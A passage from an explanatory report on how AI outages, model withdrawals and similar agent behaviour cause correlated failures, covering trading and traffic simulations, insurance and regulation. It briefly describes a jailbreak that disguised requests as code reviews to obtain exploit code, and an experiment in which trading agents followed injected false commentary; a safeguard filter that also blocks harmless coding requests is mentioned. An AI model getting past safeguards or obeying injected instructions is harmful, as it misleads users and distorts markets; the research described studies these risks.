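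Claude and Grok failed within about seven minutes of each other, and shared hosting may explain why. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok users, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. SpaceXAI didn't name the partners, but Anthropic is a large customer. It reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

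The case is still circumstantial. Anthropic did not say where its infrastructure issue was, and ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* points out that the company also uses computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, which could mean that the faults were separate or that Anthropic moved its work out of Memphis.

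There is less reason to blame shared hosting for ChatGPT's trouble. It began more than an hour later, OpenAI gave a different cause, and Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare reported no large incident at the time. ITPro mentions speculation that Claude and Grok users overwhelmed ChatGPT by switching to it. This is possible, but ChatGPT's mobile audience in early 2026 was 60 times the size of Claude's, so even a mass move from Claude would have added little to it. A surge might have affected Codex more, since many programmers use rival coding agents.

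By a rough calculation, three services that were each down 1% of the time and failed independently would all be down together for about 32 seconds a year. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were down together for at least 34 minutes. If Claude and Grok always failed together and only ChatGPT failed independently, the expected overlap would be about 53 minutes a year. A host shared by Claude and Grok could therefore make the triple outage unsurprising, even if nothing connected them to OpenAI. Outages may also cluster because all three companies are busiest during American working hours. One morning is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

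A retailer whose agent ran on Claude with Grok as its backup would have had no working model for nearly three hours that morning. GPT might have been a better backup than the headlines suggested, because the components OpenAI listed as affected belonged to ChatGPT and Codex. Agents that called GPT through the API may have kept working throughout.

### The Fable 5 suspension

A provider may also withdraw a model that is working properly. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model. Fable 5 had the same underlying capabilities as Claude Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that several accounts described this as the first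 export control on specific AI models rather than on the chips that run them.

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check the nationality of everyone who used a shared online service, so that night it disabled both models for all users worldwide, including Americans.

The government was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. One person had claimed on 10 June to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) traces the order to a separate finding by researchers at Amazon, who disguised their requests as code reviews. In one case, the model wrote code that showed how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could identify the same flaws.

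In late June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, but customers who bought the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Using a second host had protected some customers from Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, but it did not help this time because the order applied to the models wherever they ran.

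Fable 5 came back with a new filter. Government testers found that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. When the filter flags a request, Anthropic may send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A retailer that had tested its agent on Fable 5 in June would have needed to test it again in July, since some requests might go to a different model.

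Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the shutdown in detail, as does McCann, but neither gives figures for where Fable 5's users went. OpenRouter's traffic figures for July, described earlier, don't show this either. They show a large shift away from closed American models over six months, but the suspension took up less than three weeks of that period.

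The suspension of Fable 5 was an easy test of substitutability because the model was only three days old, so few deployers would have had time to build much around it. Those who had switched could go back to the Claude model they had used the week before, with the same account, message format and probably the same prompts. Rival companies also had models of similar ability, since American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If most customers coped, that is little evidence of how they would cope with losing a model they had relied on for a year, or every model from one provider.

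Mythos 5 may have been harder to replace. The government restored it to selected American organisations before it let the public use Fable 5, which suggests some of those organisations wanted it badly enough to justify an exception. But the government may just have trusted them more than the public.

On 12 June, deployers had to decide whether to wait or start moving to another model, with no way of knowing how long the suspension would last. In an ordinary outage, a deployer can expect service to return within hours, and a scheduled retirement usually comes with weeks or months of notice. In Zapier's survey, most executives thought they could change AI vendors within four weeks. A company that needed the full four weeks would still have been switching when Fable 5 returned.

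McCann quotes Alex Szabo, the founder of a technology company, who warns that a frontier model "can now go dark on a government's word". Szabo advises companies to include a second model in their contracts. In June, almost any other model would have worked as a backup, including an older one from Anthropic, because the order named only two models.

A broader order could affect several providers on the same day, even if their models shared no code, training data or data centre. If the government restricted every model above a certain level of ability, the order might cover all the leading American models, because they are so close in ability. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that weaker models could do what had alarmed the government. If so, a consistent rule would have covered those models too.

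## When agents respond to one another

Agents can cause harm together even when every model is running and every decision is sensible on its own. Suppose 1,000 retailers use purchasing agents, and a wholesaler's website shows that kettles are running low. Each agent orders a little early, as a careful buyer would. Those orders reduce the stock, so the agents see a worse shortage and order more, until they have emptied the warehouse without any of them misreading anything.

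Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, point out that harm is no longer a simple sum over agents when each one's behaviour depends on the others'. It becomes a fixed point, a level at which all the responses are consistent with one another. Suppose each purchasing agent would order a extra kettles on its own, and adds b more for every extra kettle the average agent orders. The average extra order, x, is then

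x = a + bx, so x = a / (1 − b)

If a is 10, each agent orders 20 extra kettles when b is 0.5 and 100 when b is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, orders keep growing until the stock runs out. Agents that responded to a shortage by waiting, or by buying toasters, would lower the average b, but a thousand copies of one agent are less likely to include any such agents than a mix of different agents is.

### A loop between ordinary programs

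This kind of feedback long predates language models. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value. An investment firm was using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

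High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, bought some of these contracts and then began to sell, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts that in about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) describes a loop in which this reselling raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster. If each contract changed hands five times, 100 sales would produce 500 trades, and the program would sell another 45 contracts a minute later, so b in the kettle formula would be 0.45. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., just as the E-mini hit its low for the day, according to IFM (2011).

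*The Flash Crash* analysed the trading records and found that high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the previous three days. Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the American futures regulator, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The trading programs followed fixed rules, so the episode is not evidence about how language models trade. It does show that programs can create a damaging loop without being broken or identical, since the investor's program and the high-frequency traders' programs followed different rules.

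### Fifty drivers and one warning

Language-model agents can get into a loop over something as simple as a choice of road. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a small GPT model choose between two identical roads on each of 60 days. If n of the N drivers take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. Each agent saw its own road and travel time for the previous five days. The researchers varied only the daily broadcast:

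| Broadcast to all agents | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all changed road every day |
| Yesterday's time on both roads | 71 minutes | Swung between roads, less sharply |
| Name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | Stayed close to an even split |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on one road |

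In one run without a broadcast, the agents split 29 to 21 between the two roads. The next day, all 29 on the slower road switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 ended up on the same road. After that, almost all of them switched back and forth together.

The warning stopped the agents from switching roads, but most stayed on the crowded one, apparently because they expected a rush to the emptier one. With 47 agents on one road, each trip took 95 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would have taken 26. Ten runs continued to day 100, and the crowding persisted in all of them.

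Human groups given the same tip and warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people habitually followed the tip and others avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80. A customer whose agent makes the same choices as everyone else's could therefore do worse than people who choose for themselves.

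The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model's agents settled on one road. With the warning, turning on the GPT model's reasoning cut the average trip to 70 to 75 minutes. But agents using a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, with its default reasoning crowded onto one road even without the warning. Every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the tip.

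Ezaki and colleagues varied what they told copies of the same model, but did not mix different models in one group. In groups of 20 agents, the average trip took 65 minutes when five agents received a warning and the rest received yesterday's times, compared with 71 minutes when none received the warning and 95 when all did. Varying the information agents receive can therefore provide some of the benefit of varying the models.

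### Alike by default, alike for a reward

Agents may make the same choice out of habit or because they expect to gain from matching. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by asking 16 models and 301 people to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One group just answered, a second was offered a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third was offered a reward for giving a different answer. People could win a dollar, while the models' reward existed only in the prompt. The figures below show how often two partners gave the same answer.

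| Partners | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity in the first column primary monoculture. They call the changes from it strategic monoculture, in which agents adjust how similar they are to suit the incentive. The models answered "1" 5.8% of the time when asked for any positive number and 78.8% of the time when they had to match answers. They were better than people at giving the same answer but worse at giving different ones.

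The models could produce alternatives. When the researchers told them to list 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time. Models that reason before answering were also better at giving different answers. Raising the temperature to add randomness helped too little to distinguish from chance. Giving each copy the profile of a different person made the models behave more like humans, but a difference remained.

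Pairing different models reduced unwanted matches from 27% to 9%, so a varied population would have an advantage wherever agents need to spread out. However, each agent in that experiment answered only once and never saw the result. Even with repetition, agents don't necessarily learn to spread out. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) used a classic problem in which many agents decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't full. Language-model agents coordinated no better than people or simple programs.

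### Seven models and 64 trading scenarios

Financial markets combine both problems, because traders see the same news and their orders change the price everyone sees next. Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that trading agents could amplify price swings if they react in unison. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how similar trading models are, then what happens when they trade together.

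In the first test, the researchers gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five replies to each scenario, then removed the part of its trading that followed the price gap, which would push the price towards its true value. Finally, they measured how far the remainders moved together across all 21 pairs of models.

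Pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests had more strongly correlated remainders. Sharing a provider made no detectable difference. Together, capability and shared provider explained 48% of the variation in correlation between pairs using one measure of capability and 58% using another. Because the remainders are correlated, averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half the variance of a single model's remainder, about as much as averaging over two independent traders. Correlation limits the effective number of deployers in the same way.

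These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be, because each model appears in six pairs and one unusual model can shift all six. A standard regression therefore overstates the certainty. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies. Any seven of them form only three pairs with a shared provider, far too few to show that providers don't matter. The two capability measures also rank some models differently. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, is third of the eight on one and second from last on the other.

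The remainder includes each model's response to trends and analysts' opinions. Two good traders might rightly respond to these in the same way, so the remainder isn't necessarily a mistake either. The link with capability does fit the leaderboard studies, in which more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers.

### One price shock, with and without false news

In the second test, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after about a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Language-model agents traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the average net purchase.

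Suppose all the traders are agents that buy λ shares for every dollar by which the price is below its true value, and each share of average net buying raises the price by δ dollars. Then

next gap = (1 − δλ) × current gap

Suppose λ is 1.5, close to the figure for one of the models, and δ is 0.2. When the value jumps to 120, each agent buys 30 shares and the price rises from 100 to 106. The gap between price and value is now 14, so each agent buys 21 shares and the price rises to 110.2. After ten rounds the price is within a dollar of the true value.

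If the market is thinner and δ is 1.5, the same first purchase sends the price to 145. The agents correctly see that the share is overpriced and sell, and the price drops to 88.75. The swings then grow, even though every order is in the right direction. This calculation leaves out the simulation's limits on cash and shareholdings. In the simulation, agents brought the price closer to its true value, and the average pricing error shrank as the number of agents increased, for all three models tested.

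*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers and discover the right price by trading. Markets of language-model agents came less close to that price than markets of people did, even though each agent received a slightly noisy estimate of the true value.

Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight pieces of false commentary in every round. Each piece contained the claim that the estimate was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. After the jump to 120, an agent that believed this would value the share at between 92 and 96, so it would sell at 100 when it should buy. If all the agents believed it, the price would settle about 26 dollars below the true value.

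When all the traders were language-model agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards its true value, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With neutral commentary, all of the orders from these three models moved the price towards its true value.

The researchers ran each condition five times with sound information and three times with commentary. An increase of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact multiple is uncertain. Because the commentary included an instruction, the experiment also partly measured whether agents follow instructions, as prompt injection tests do.

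Ross and colleagues argue that using more models from more providers would not address the main cause of correlated failure. Their simulation can't support this, because each market contained only one model besides the noise traders. The researchers also gave everyone the same false commentary, which would have correlated the agents' errors whatever models they used. The argument therefore depends on the 21 model pairs, only three of which shared a provider.

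### Markets with several models

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, did test a mixed market. Six agents forecast the price of an asset worth 60, and their forecasts set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

High forecasts are therefore partly self-fulfilling. The researchers tested six models from several developers. In single-model markets, two models always produced bubbles and the other four never did. The researchers defined a bubble as prices above 300 for at least three periods in a row. When all six models traded together, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs.

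The mixed market was thus safer than one with only bubble-forming models, but more dangerous than one with only stable models. Some stable models changed their behaviour in mixed markets rather than simply holding the price down. In a market with five bubble-forming Qwen agents, Gemini 3 Flash began by forecasting 60, then started to predict what the others would forecast. It earned more than they did and made the bubbles shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but more cautiously, and it slowed the bubbles' growth. Saxena and colleagues tried only one combination of six different models, so other mixtures could be more or less stable.

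*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) suggests that shared trading rules can matter more than shared models. Its simulation contains no language models and takes its correlation between providers from Ross and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for their findings. The simulated agents form opinions about 20 stocks, but many also follow automatic rules that sell when volatility rises or losses mount. Differences of opinion mostly move money from one stock to another, while the rules make many agents cut their holdings of all stocks at the same time. Spreading clients across more providers hardly changed the worst market-wide selling. Varying the rules, spreading sales over several days and limiting the agents' total trading reduced it by 63% when used together.

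The number of providers mattered much more when false information reached only one of them. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served about 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same false information reached every provider, both markets fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%.

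## What spreading across models protects against

A second model helps most against faults that affect only one of the two, as in Kohli's simulated market. The protection also depends on how a firm uses the second model. It can take over during an outage, check the first model's decisions, or handle a share of the work so that one fault affects only part of it.

Using several models may provide none of these protections. Tieman and Markou borrow a distinction from ecology between functional diversity, which widens the range of things a system can do, and response diversity, which means that parts doing the same job react differently to a disturbance. If the retailer uses one model to read photographs of broken kettles and another to write replies, it has functional diversity, but losing either model still stops its refunds.

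### Fallbacks, second opinions and divided work

A fallback covers outages, withdrawals and rate limits but does nothing about wrong answers. The retailer has to adapt its prompts, review another supplier's security and run new tests whenever either model changes. The fallback won't work if both models depend on a cloud or gateway that has failed, or if the second account's request limit is too low. It can also stop working through neglect, for example when an access key expires unnoticed. To catch such problems, the retailer could send 1% of its live tickets to the backup all year. That is about ten a week, enough to show the connection works but too few to reveal a small drop in quality.

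The retailer gets a second opinion by sending every ticket to both models and passing disagreements to staff. This catches mistakes that only one model makes, including some caused by silent serving faults. It roughly doubles the number of model calls and takes up staff time every day. It misses mistakes that both models make. These may become more common if the second model is given the first one's answer and follows it, so the retailer should request the two answers separately. A customer's hidden instruction still reaches both models, but the attack has to work on both.

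Dividing tickets at random between two models limits a fault in either one to about half the customers, even before anyone notices it. It also makes faults easier to notice. With 50,000 tickets a year, each model handles about 480 a week. If both normally refuse the claim in 10% of tickets and a fault raises one model's rate to 20%, that model refuses about 96 a week while the other refuses 48. Chance would very rarely produce such a gap, and a busy season or a new product wouldn't explain it, because either would affect both halves alike.

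This requires the retailer to keep two versions of its agent in daily use and give both suppliers customer data. If one model is weaker, half the customers get worse service. An attacker can also resubmit a claim until it reaches the weaker model. When one model goes down, the other helps only if it can handle the whole load.

### Choosing a second model by joint failure

Suppose the retailer wants a second model to check its refund decisions and has three candidates. It runs them on 5,000 old tickets, each with one right answer, either to grant the refund or to refuse it. Its current model gets 100 wrong. A missed error costs $30 on average, and a staff check costs $5 and always finds the right answer. Extra model calls cost $1,000 a year. Adapting and maintaining the second model costs $1,000 a year if it comes from the current provider and $4,000 if it comes from another. The yearly cost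 below is for 50,000 tickets.

| Second model | Errors | Errors shared with current model | Disagreements | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | $30,000 |
| Same provider's smaller model | 110 | 70 | 70 | $26,500 |
| Best-known rival | 100 | 45 | 110 | $24,000 |
| Smaller laboratory's model | 150 | 12 | 226 | $19,900 |

A retailer that chose by brand or average score would probably pick the best-known rival. The smaller laboratory's model makes 50% more errors, but it repeats far fewer of the current model's. It leaves 120 missed errors a year, compared with 450 for the rival, and the reduction more than pays for the additional staff checks. Its errors still aren't independent of the current model's, because the two models share 12 errors in the sample and independent models would share about three.

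If a missed error costs less than about $18, the retailer does best without a second model. If it costs more than about $19, the smaller laboratory's model is the cheapest choice. The best-known rival is never the cheapest.

Checking all 5,000 tickets by hand would cost $25,000, more than two years' savings, and the models might be retired before the savings covered it. To choose a second model, the retailer needs to check only the tickets on which at least one candidate disagrees with the current model. When all four models give the same answer, they are either all right or all wrong, so the choice of second model would not change the outcome. There are at most 406 tickets with a disagreement, which would cost about $2,000 to check. Checking them would show which model to choose, but not how many errors would remain.

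Because replies vary, a random slip can look like a lasting weakness if each ticket is run only once. In benchmark tests, Tieman and Markou ran every question five times on each model and paired each answer from one model with each answer from the other, giving up to 25 pairings. If the current model gets a ticket wrong in two of five runs and the candidate in one, both are wrong in two of the 25 pairings, or 8%. Tieman and Markou also recommend comparing whole configurations, including instructions, memory and tools, since these can change how an agent fails. The retailer should therefore test each candidate inside its own agent.

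A fallback handles tickets only while the current model is down. If that is 1% of the time, it handles about 500 tickets a year. The rival would get about ten of them wrong and the smaller laboratory's model about 15, a difference worth $150. Separate hosting and enough capacity matter much more than that difference. The same provider's smaller model is a poor fallback, even if it needs almost no adaptation, because it may well be down at the same time as the current one.

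### Protections that work with a single model

Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for loan losses:

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

A second opinion mainly reduces the chance of a harmful action, and dividing the work reduces the blast radius, which is how far the harm reaches. Other protections can have the same effects, often with fewer resources.

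Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage each successful attack can do. If one attack in 200 succeeds and each success wins a $500 refund, an attacker gains an average of $2.50 per attempt. Lowering the agent's refund limit to $50 cuts that to 25 cents, whichever model the agent uses. The retailer's staff must then spend time approving larger refunds.

An ordinary program can also check that a refund doesn't exceed the price paid and that the customer hasn't already received one. It doesn't read the customer's message, so instructions hidden there have no effect on it. But it can enforce only rules that someone can write down precisely, and it can't tell whether a kettle was really broken. It may also be built on the same mistaken assumption as the system it checks, as happened with CrowdStrike's screening program.

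A second harness protects against faults like those in Claude Code in 2026, but not against the model's own mistakes. Keeping an earlier version of the harness ready to restore costs less than maintaining two harnesses, although the earlier and current versions may share an old flaw. The retailer can also try each new model version on a few tickets first. This is cheap, but it catches only faults that show up during the trial, and it can't keep an old model available after the provider shuts it down.

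Manual operation covers every kind of model failure if there are enough people. The retailer receives about 137 tickets a day. At ten minutes each, these take about 23 hours, so three trained employees could keep up for a day. A company with 100 times as many tickets would need nearly 300. Staff also forget how to do work they never practise, so a manual backup needs drills just as a second model does.

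Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection can't replace prevention for harm that nobody can undo, such as sending a customer's address to a violent former partner. Their proof assumes that a reviewer can't stop the action before it happens, so a harness that waits for a person's approval would count as prevention. The result is a good reason to require approval before irreversible actions and reserve later checks for mistaken refunds and other errors that the retailer can correct.

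### The case against using several models

Spreading work can mean giving some of it to a worse model. If the retailer divided its tickets evenly between its current model and the smaller laboratory's, it would expect 1,250 errors a year instead of 1,000. It would be accepting those extra errors to limit the damage from a large fault that might never happen. That may be sensible for a hospital, where one very bad day can kill patients, but a kettle shop could reasonably decide against it.

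Using more suppliers also creates more places where customer data can leak. If each supplier has a 2% chance of a breach in a year and the breaches are independent, using three raises the chance of at least one from 2% to 5.9%. A backup makes a total outage less likely but a leak more likely, because a thief needs to break into only one supplier. The retailer can limit this risk by removing names and addresses from tickets before sending them out, if the agent can do its job without those details.

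Using several models makes expertise harder to build. A team that works with one model every day learns which instructions it follows incorrectly and which tools it misuses. With three models, the same team has about a third as much time for each, so it may miss faults that a specialist would spot. It may also lose a volume discount by splitting its orders. For a small deployer, one robust model with tight permissions and a simple fallback is probably safer than three models that nobody understands well.

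These calculations count only the deployer's own losses. Nagaraj and Lee show that when failures can spread between firms, each firm underinvests in prevention because part of the benefit goes to others. The shortfall grows with the firm's systemic reach. They conclude that society should limit shared dependence on any one foundation model before failures occur, since monitoring can't remove the risk that all its users share. Their numbers are illustrative and don't establish how strict such a limit should be. A limit on providers' market shares would achieve less if rival models make the same mistakes, and it would push some deployers towards weaker models.

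### When one fault leads to many insurance claims

A single fault can leave an insurer paying many customers at once, a risk insurers call accumulation. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers for up to $50,000 each and charges each a premium of $1,000 a year, for a total of $1 million. Separate failures at ten retailers would cost it at most $500,000. If 600 of the retailers use the same provider and an outage there leads each of them to claim the full $50,000, the insurer owes $30 million, equal to 30 years of premiums.

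Insurers manage similar risks from hurricanes by selling policies in many regions. This works less well for AI because firms in different regions can use the same model. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports the reinsurance broker's warning that flaws in widely used models could cause correlated losses across industries and countries. The broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla also say that a portfolio can seem diverse while its losses remain correlated, Asia Insurance Review reports. Swiss Re's research institute says that data on past losses are still very limited, according to Reinsurance News.

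Trout and colleagues say that most of the insured risk from AI agents falls under cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither include nor exclude AI losses, so insurers haven't charged for it. Insurers call this silent coverage. The paper cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they only hint at a gap between underwriters' confidence and how well businesses manage the risk.

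Even a policy that mentions AI has to define what counts as one event. Suppose a company sells support agents to 300 shops, and one faulty model update costs each shop $8,000. The company's policy pays up to $1 million per event, after the company pays the first $10,000. If the insurer treats the claims as 300 events, each falls below $10,000 and the insurer pays nothing. If it treats the update as one event, the losses total $2.4 million and it pays the full $1 million. If the individual claims were larger, the company could receive more by having them counted separately. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to consider stating in advance which common causes make separate losses count as one event.

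They also recommend that insurers explicitly cover agents, except for the provider failures they consider uninsurable for now. Some insurers exclude much more. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion, broad enough to apply to almost any use of AI, for several types of professional and management liability cover. Such wording removes cover for ordinary, separate mistakes as well as market-wide ones.

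Insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley, however, were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies applied to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to an August Reuters report cited by Cueto (2026) in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*. Even cyber policies that clearly cover a supplier's outage often pay only after a waiting period, commonly eight to twelve hours. OpenAI's outage of nearly seven hours in July 2026 would have ended before such a policy paid anything.

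Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of explicit cover by 2030 if they shared data and agreed on standards. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and many other contributors work for insurers, brokers or AI laboratories, so they have an interest in such a market. They accept that private insurers can't cover the worst cases alone. They estimate that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers then withdrew their cover, as they did with terrorism cover after the September 2001 attacks. They propose remedies including a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers, bonds that pass catastrophe losses to investors, and government support.

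### The Zurich and St. Gallen study

In November 2026, the insurer Zurich and Switzerland's University of St.Gallen published *AI Resilience*, a study of how AI losses might spread. Its main finding is that seemingly independent systems share hidden weaknesses, which could let failures spread through whole industries. The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September.

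They distinguish concentration on shared suppliers from correlation between separate systems, which is harder to see. Cueto reports that correlation might be discovered only through a pattern of claims, complaints or lawsuits at unrelated companies.

The researchers also sort risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. A wrongly refused refund falls in the zone of limited, understandable losses, which ordinary policies can in principle cover. A provider's outage falls in a second zone because it has a clear cause but can affect many companies. If the retailer's model refused certain customers for reasons nobody could reconstruct, that risk would fall in a third zone, where liability is unclear. The last zone covers systemic losses whose causes and size hardly anyone could determine in advance. A risk can move between zones as firms adopt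 AI or improve their controls.

The zones help a firm decide what to ask its insurer, but they don't show how likely any loss is. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that the scheme is purely conceptual. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) adds that the study did not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. Nearly three-quarters of the interviewees work for Zurich, so the study is best read as an account of one large insurer's concerns. The leaderboard studies are much stronger evidence that rival models make the same mistakes.

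The researchers' practical advice is still sound. They tell companies to trace their dependencies beyond direct suppliers, and to test whether they can override the AI, switch to another system or carry on without it. They also suggest watching for signs of trouble in insurance, such as higher premiums, lower coverage limits, more exclusions and stricter demands for documents. Some of those changes could come from a bad year across cyber insurance, so a company would need to find out why its premium had risen.

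### How current rules reach model providers

European law already regulates the suppliers that banks and insurers depend on. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers digital services broadly, and a model that a bank calls over the internet very probably counts as one. The bank must list the contract in a register that it gives to its supervisor. If the model supports a critical function, the bank must also have an exit plan and a contract that requires the provider to keep the service running during a transition period.

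DORA also lets Europe's financial supervisors directly oversee suppliers they have designated as critical. One criterion is how hard the supplier would be to replace. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included Amazon, Google and Microsoft for their cloud businesses, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses Claude is therefore buying from a designated supplier if it gets the model through Amazon's cloud, but not if it buys directly from Anthropic.

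Once a supplier is designated, the supervisors can demand information from it, inspect it and issue recommendations. They can fine it for not cooperating with their inquiries, but they can't order it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to stop using the service, but that threat is weak when banks have no alternative ready.

Britain's regime for critical third parties took effect at the same time. The Treasury designates a supplier if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system, and regulators can then require resilience tests and incident reports. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the important AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Both regimes protect the financial system, so neither would help the kettle retailer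 unless its provider also served many banks.

The European Union's Data Act has a wider reach. Since September 2025 it has given customers of "data processing services", mainly cloud computing, the right to leave on no more than two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if that is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027 providers can no longer charge for switching.

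It is less clear whether these rules cover a model interface. The Data Act defines the service as on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that customers can configure. A platform that stores an agent's files, memory and tools fits this definition well, while an interface that only returns text fits it less obviously. Even where the rules apply, the retailer gets its own data but not the provider's trade secrets, which may include the weights of a fine-tuned model. The duty to help customers achieve equivalent results at a new supplier covers only basic infrastructure, such as servers and storage, and the Act does not require providers to make old prompts work on a new model.

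### What other rules could add

Reid and colleagues explain why deployers can't solve all of this alone. An organisation can control every agent in its own system. But when several organisations share a marketplace, each has to rely on common rules, and on the open internet no central authority governs the agents. The following measures address problems that a single deployer can't fully control.

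| Measure | Problem it addresses | Who could require it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer retirement notice | Rushed and late migrations | Large customers, financial regulators, legislators |
| Portability | High switching costs | European Union, public buyers |
| Independent audit | Faults that buyers can't see | Legislators, insurers, public buyers |
| Incident reporting | Firms unaware that they share a fault | Legislators, financial regulators |
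| Measurement of correlation | Unknown overlap between rival models | Financial regulators, Lloyd's, government AI institutes |

Longer notice has the most direct evidence, since Kim found that open-source developers moved late less often when they had more time. A European bank can already use DORA's transition period to negotiate for longer notice. But the provider then has to keep old models running on chips it could use for new ones, and customers may stay longer on models that are easier to attack. Notice also doesn't help when a sudden order withdraws a model, as happened with Fable 5.

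Portability rules are most useful for stored data, tools and message formats. They could stop agent platforms from becoming as hard to leave as clouds, and they would help more if adopted before deployers have moved years of records onto those platforms. The hardest part of replacing a model is finding out whether the new one does the job as well. Regulators can't transfer that knowledge, but they could require providers to let customers use their own logs for testing.

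Independent audits had the largest effect in Burnat and Davidson's model, but real auditors are less reliable than those in the model. If one firm audited every major provider with the same checklist, a flaw in the checklist would affect the whole market. An insurer or public buyer could accept audits from several firms and ask each firm to choose some of its tests independently.

Incident reports would help most with faults that each deployer sees as its own bad luck. Deployers would need to record the model version, host, harness and time so that reports could be compared. Trout and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, based on American rules for cyberattacks, and a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest, based on NASA's aviation database. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Its definition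 covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, so a fault that made agents wrongly refuse kettle refunds for three weeks would probably not qualify.

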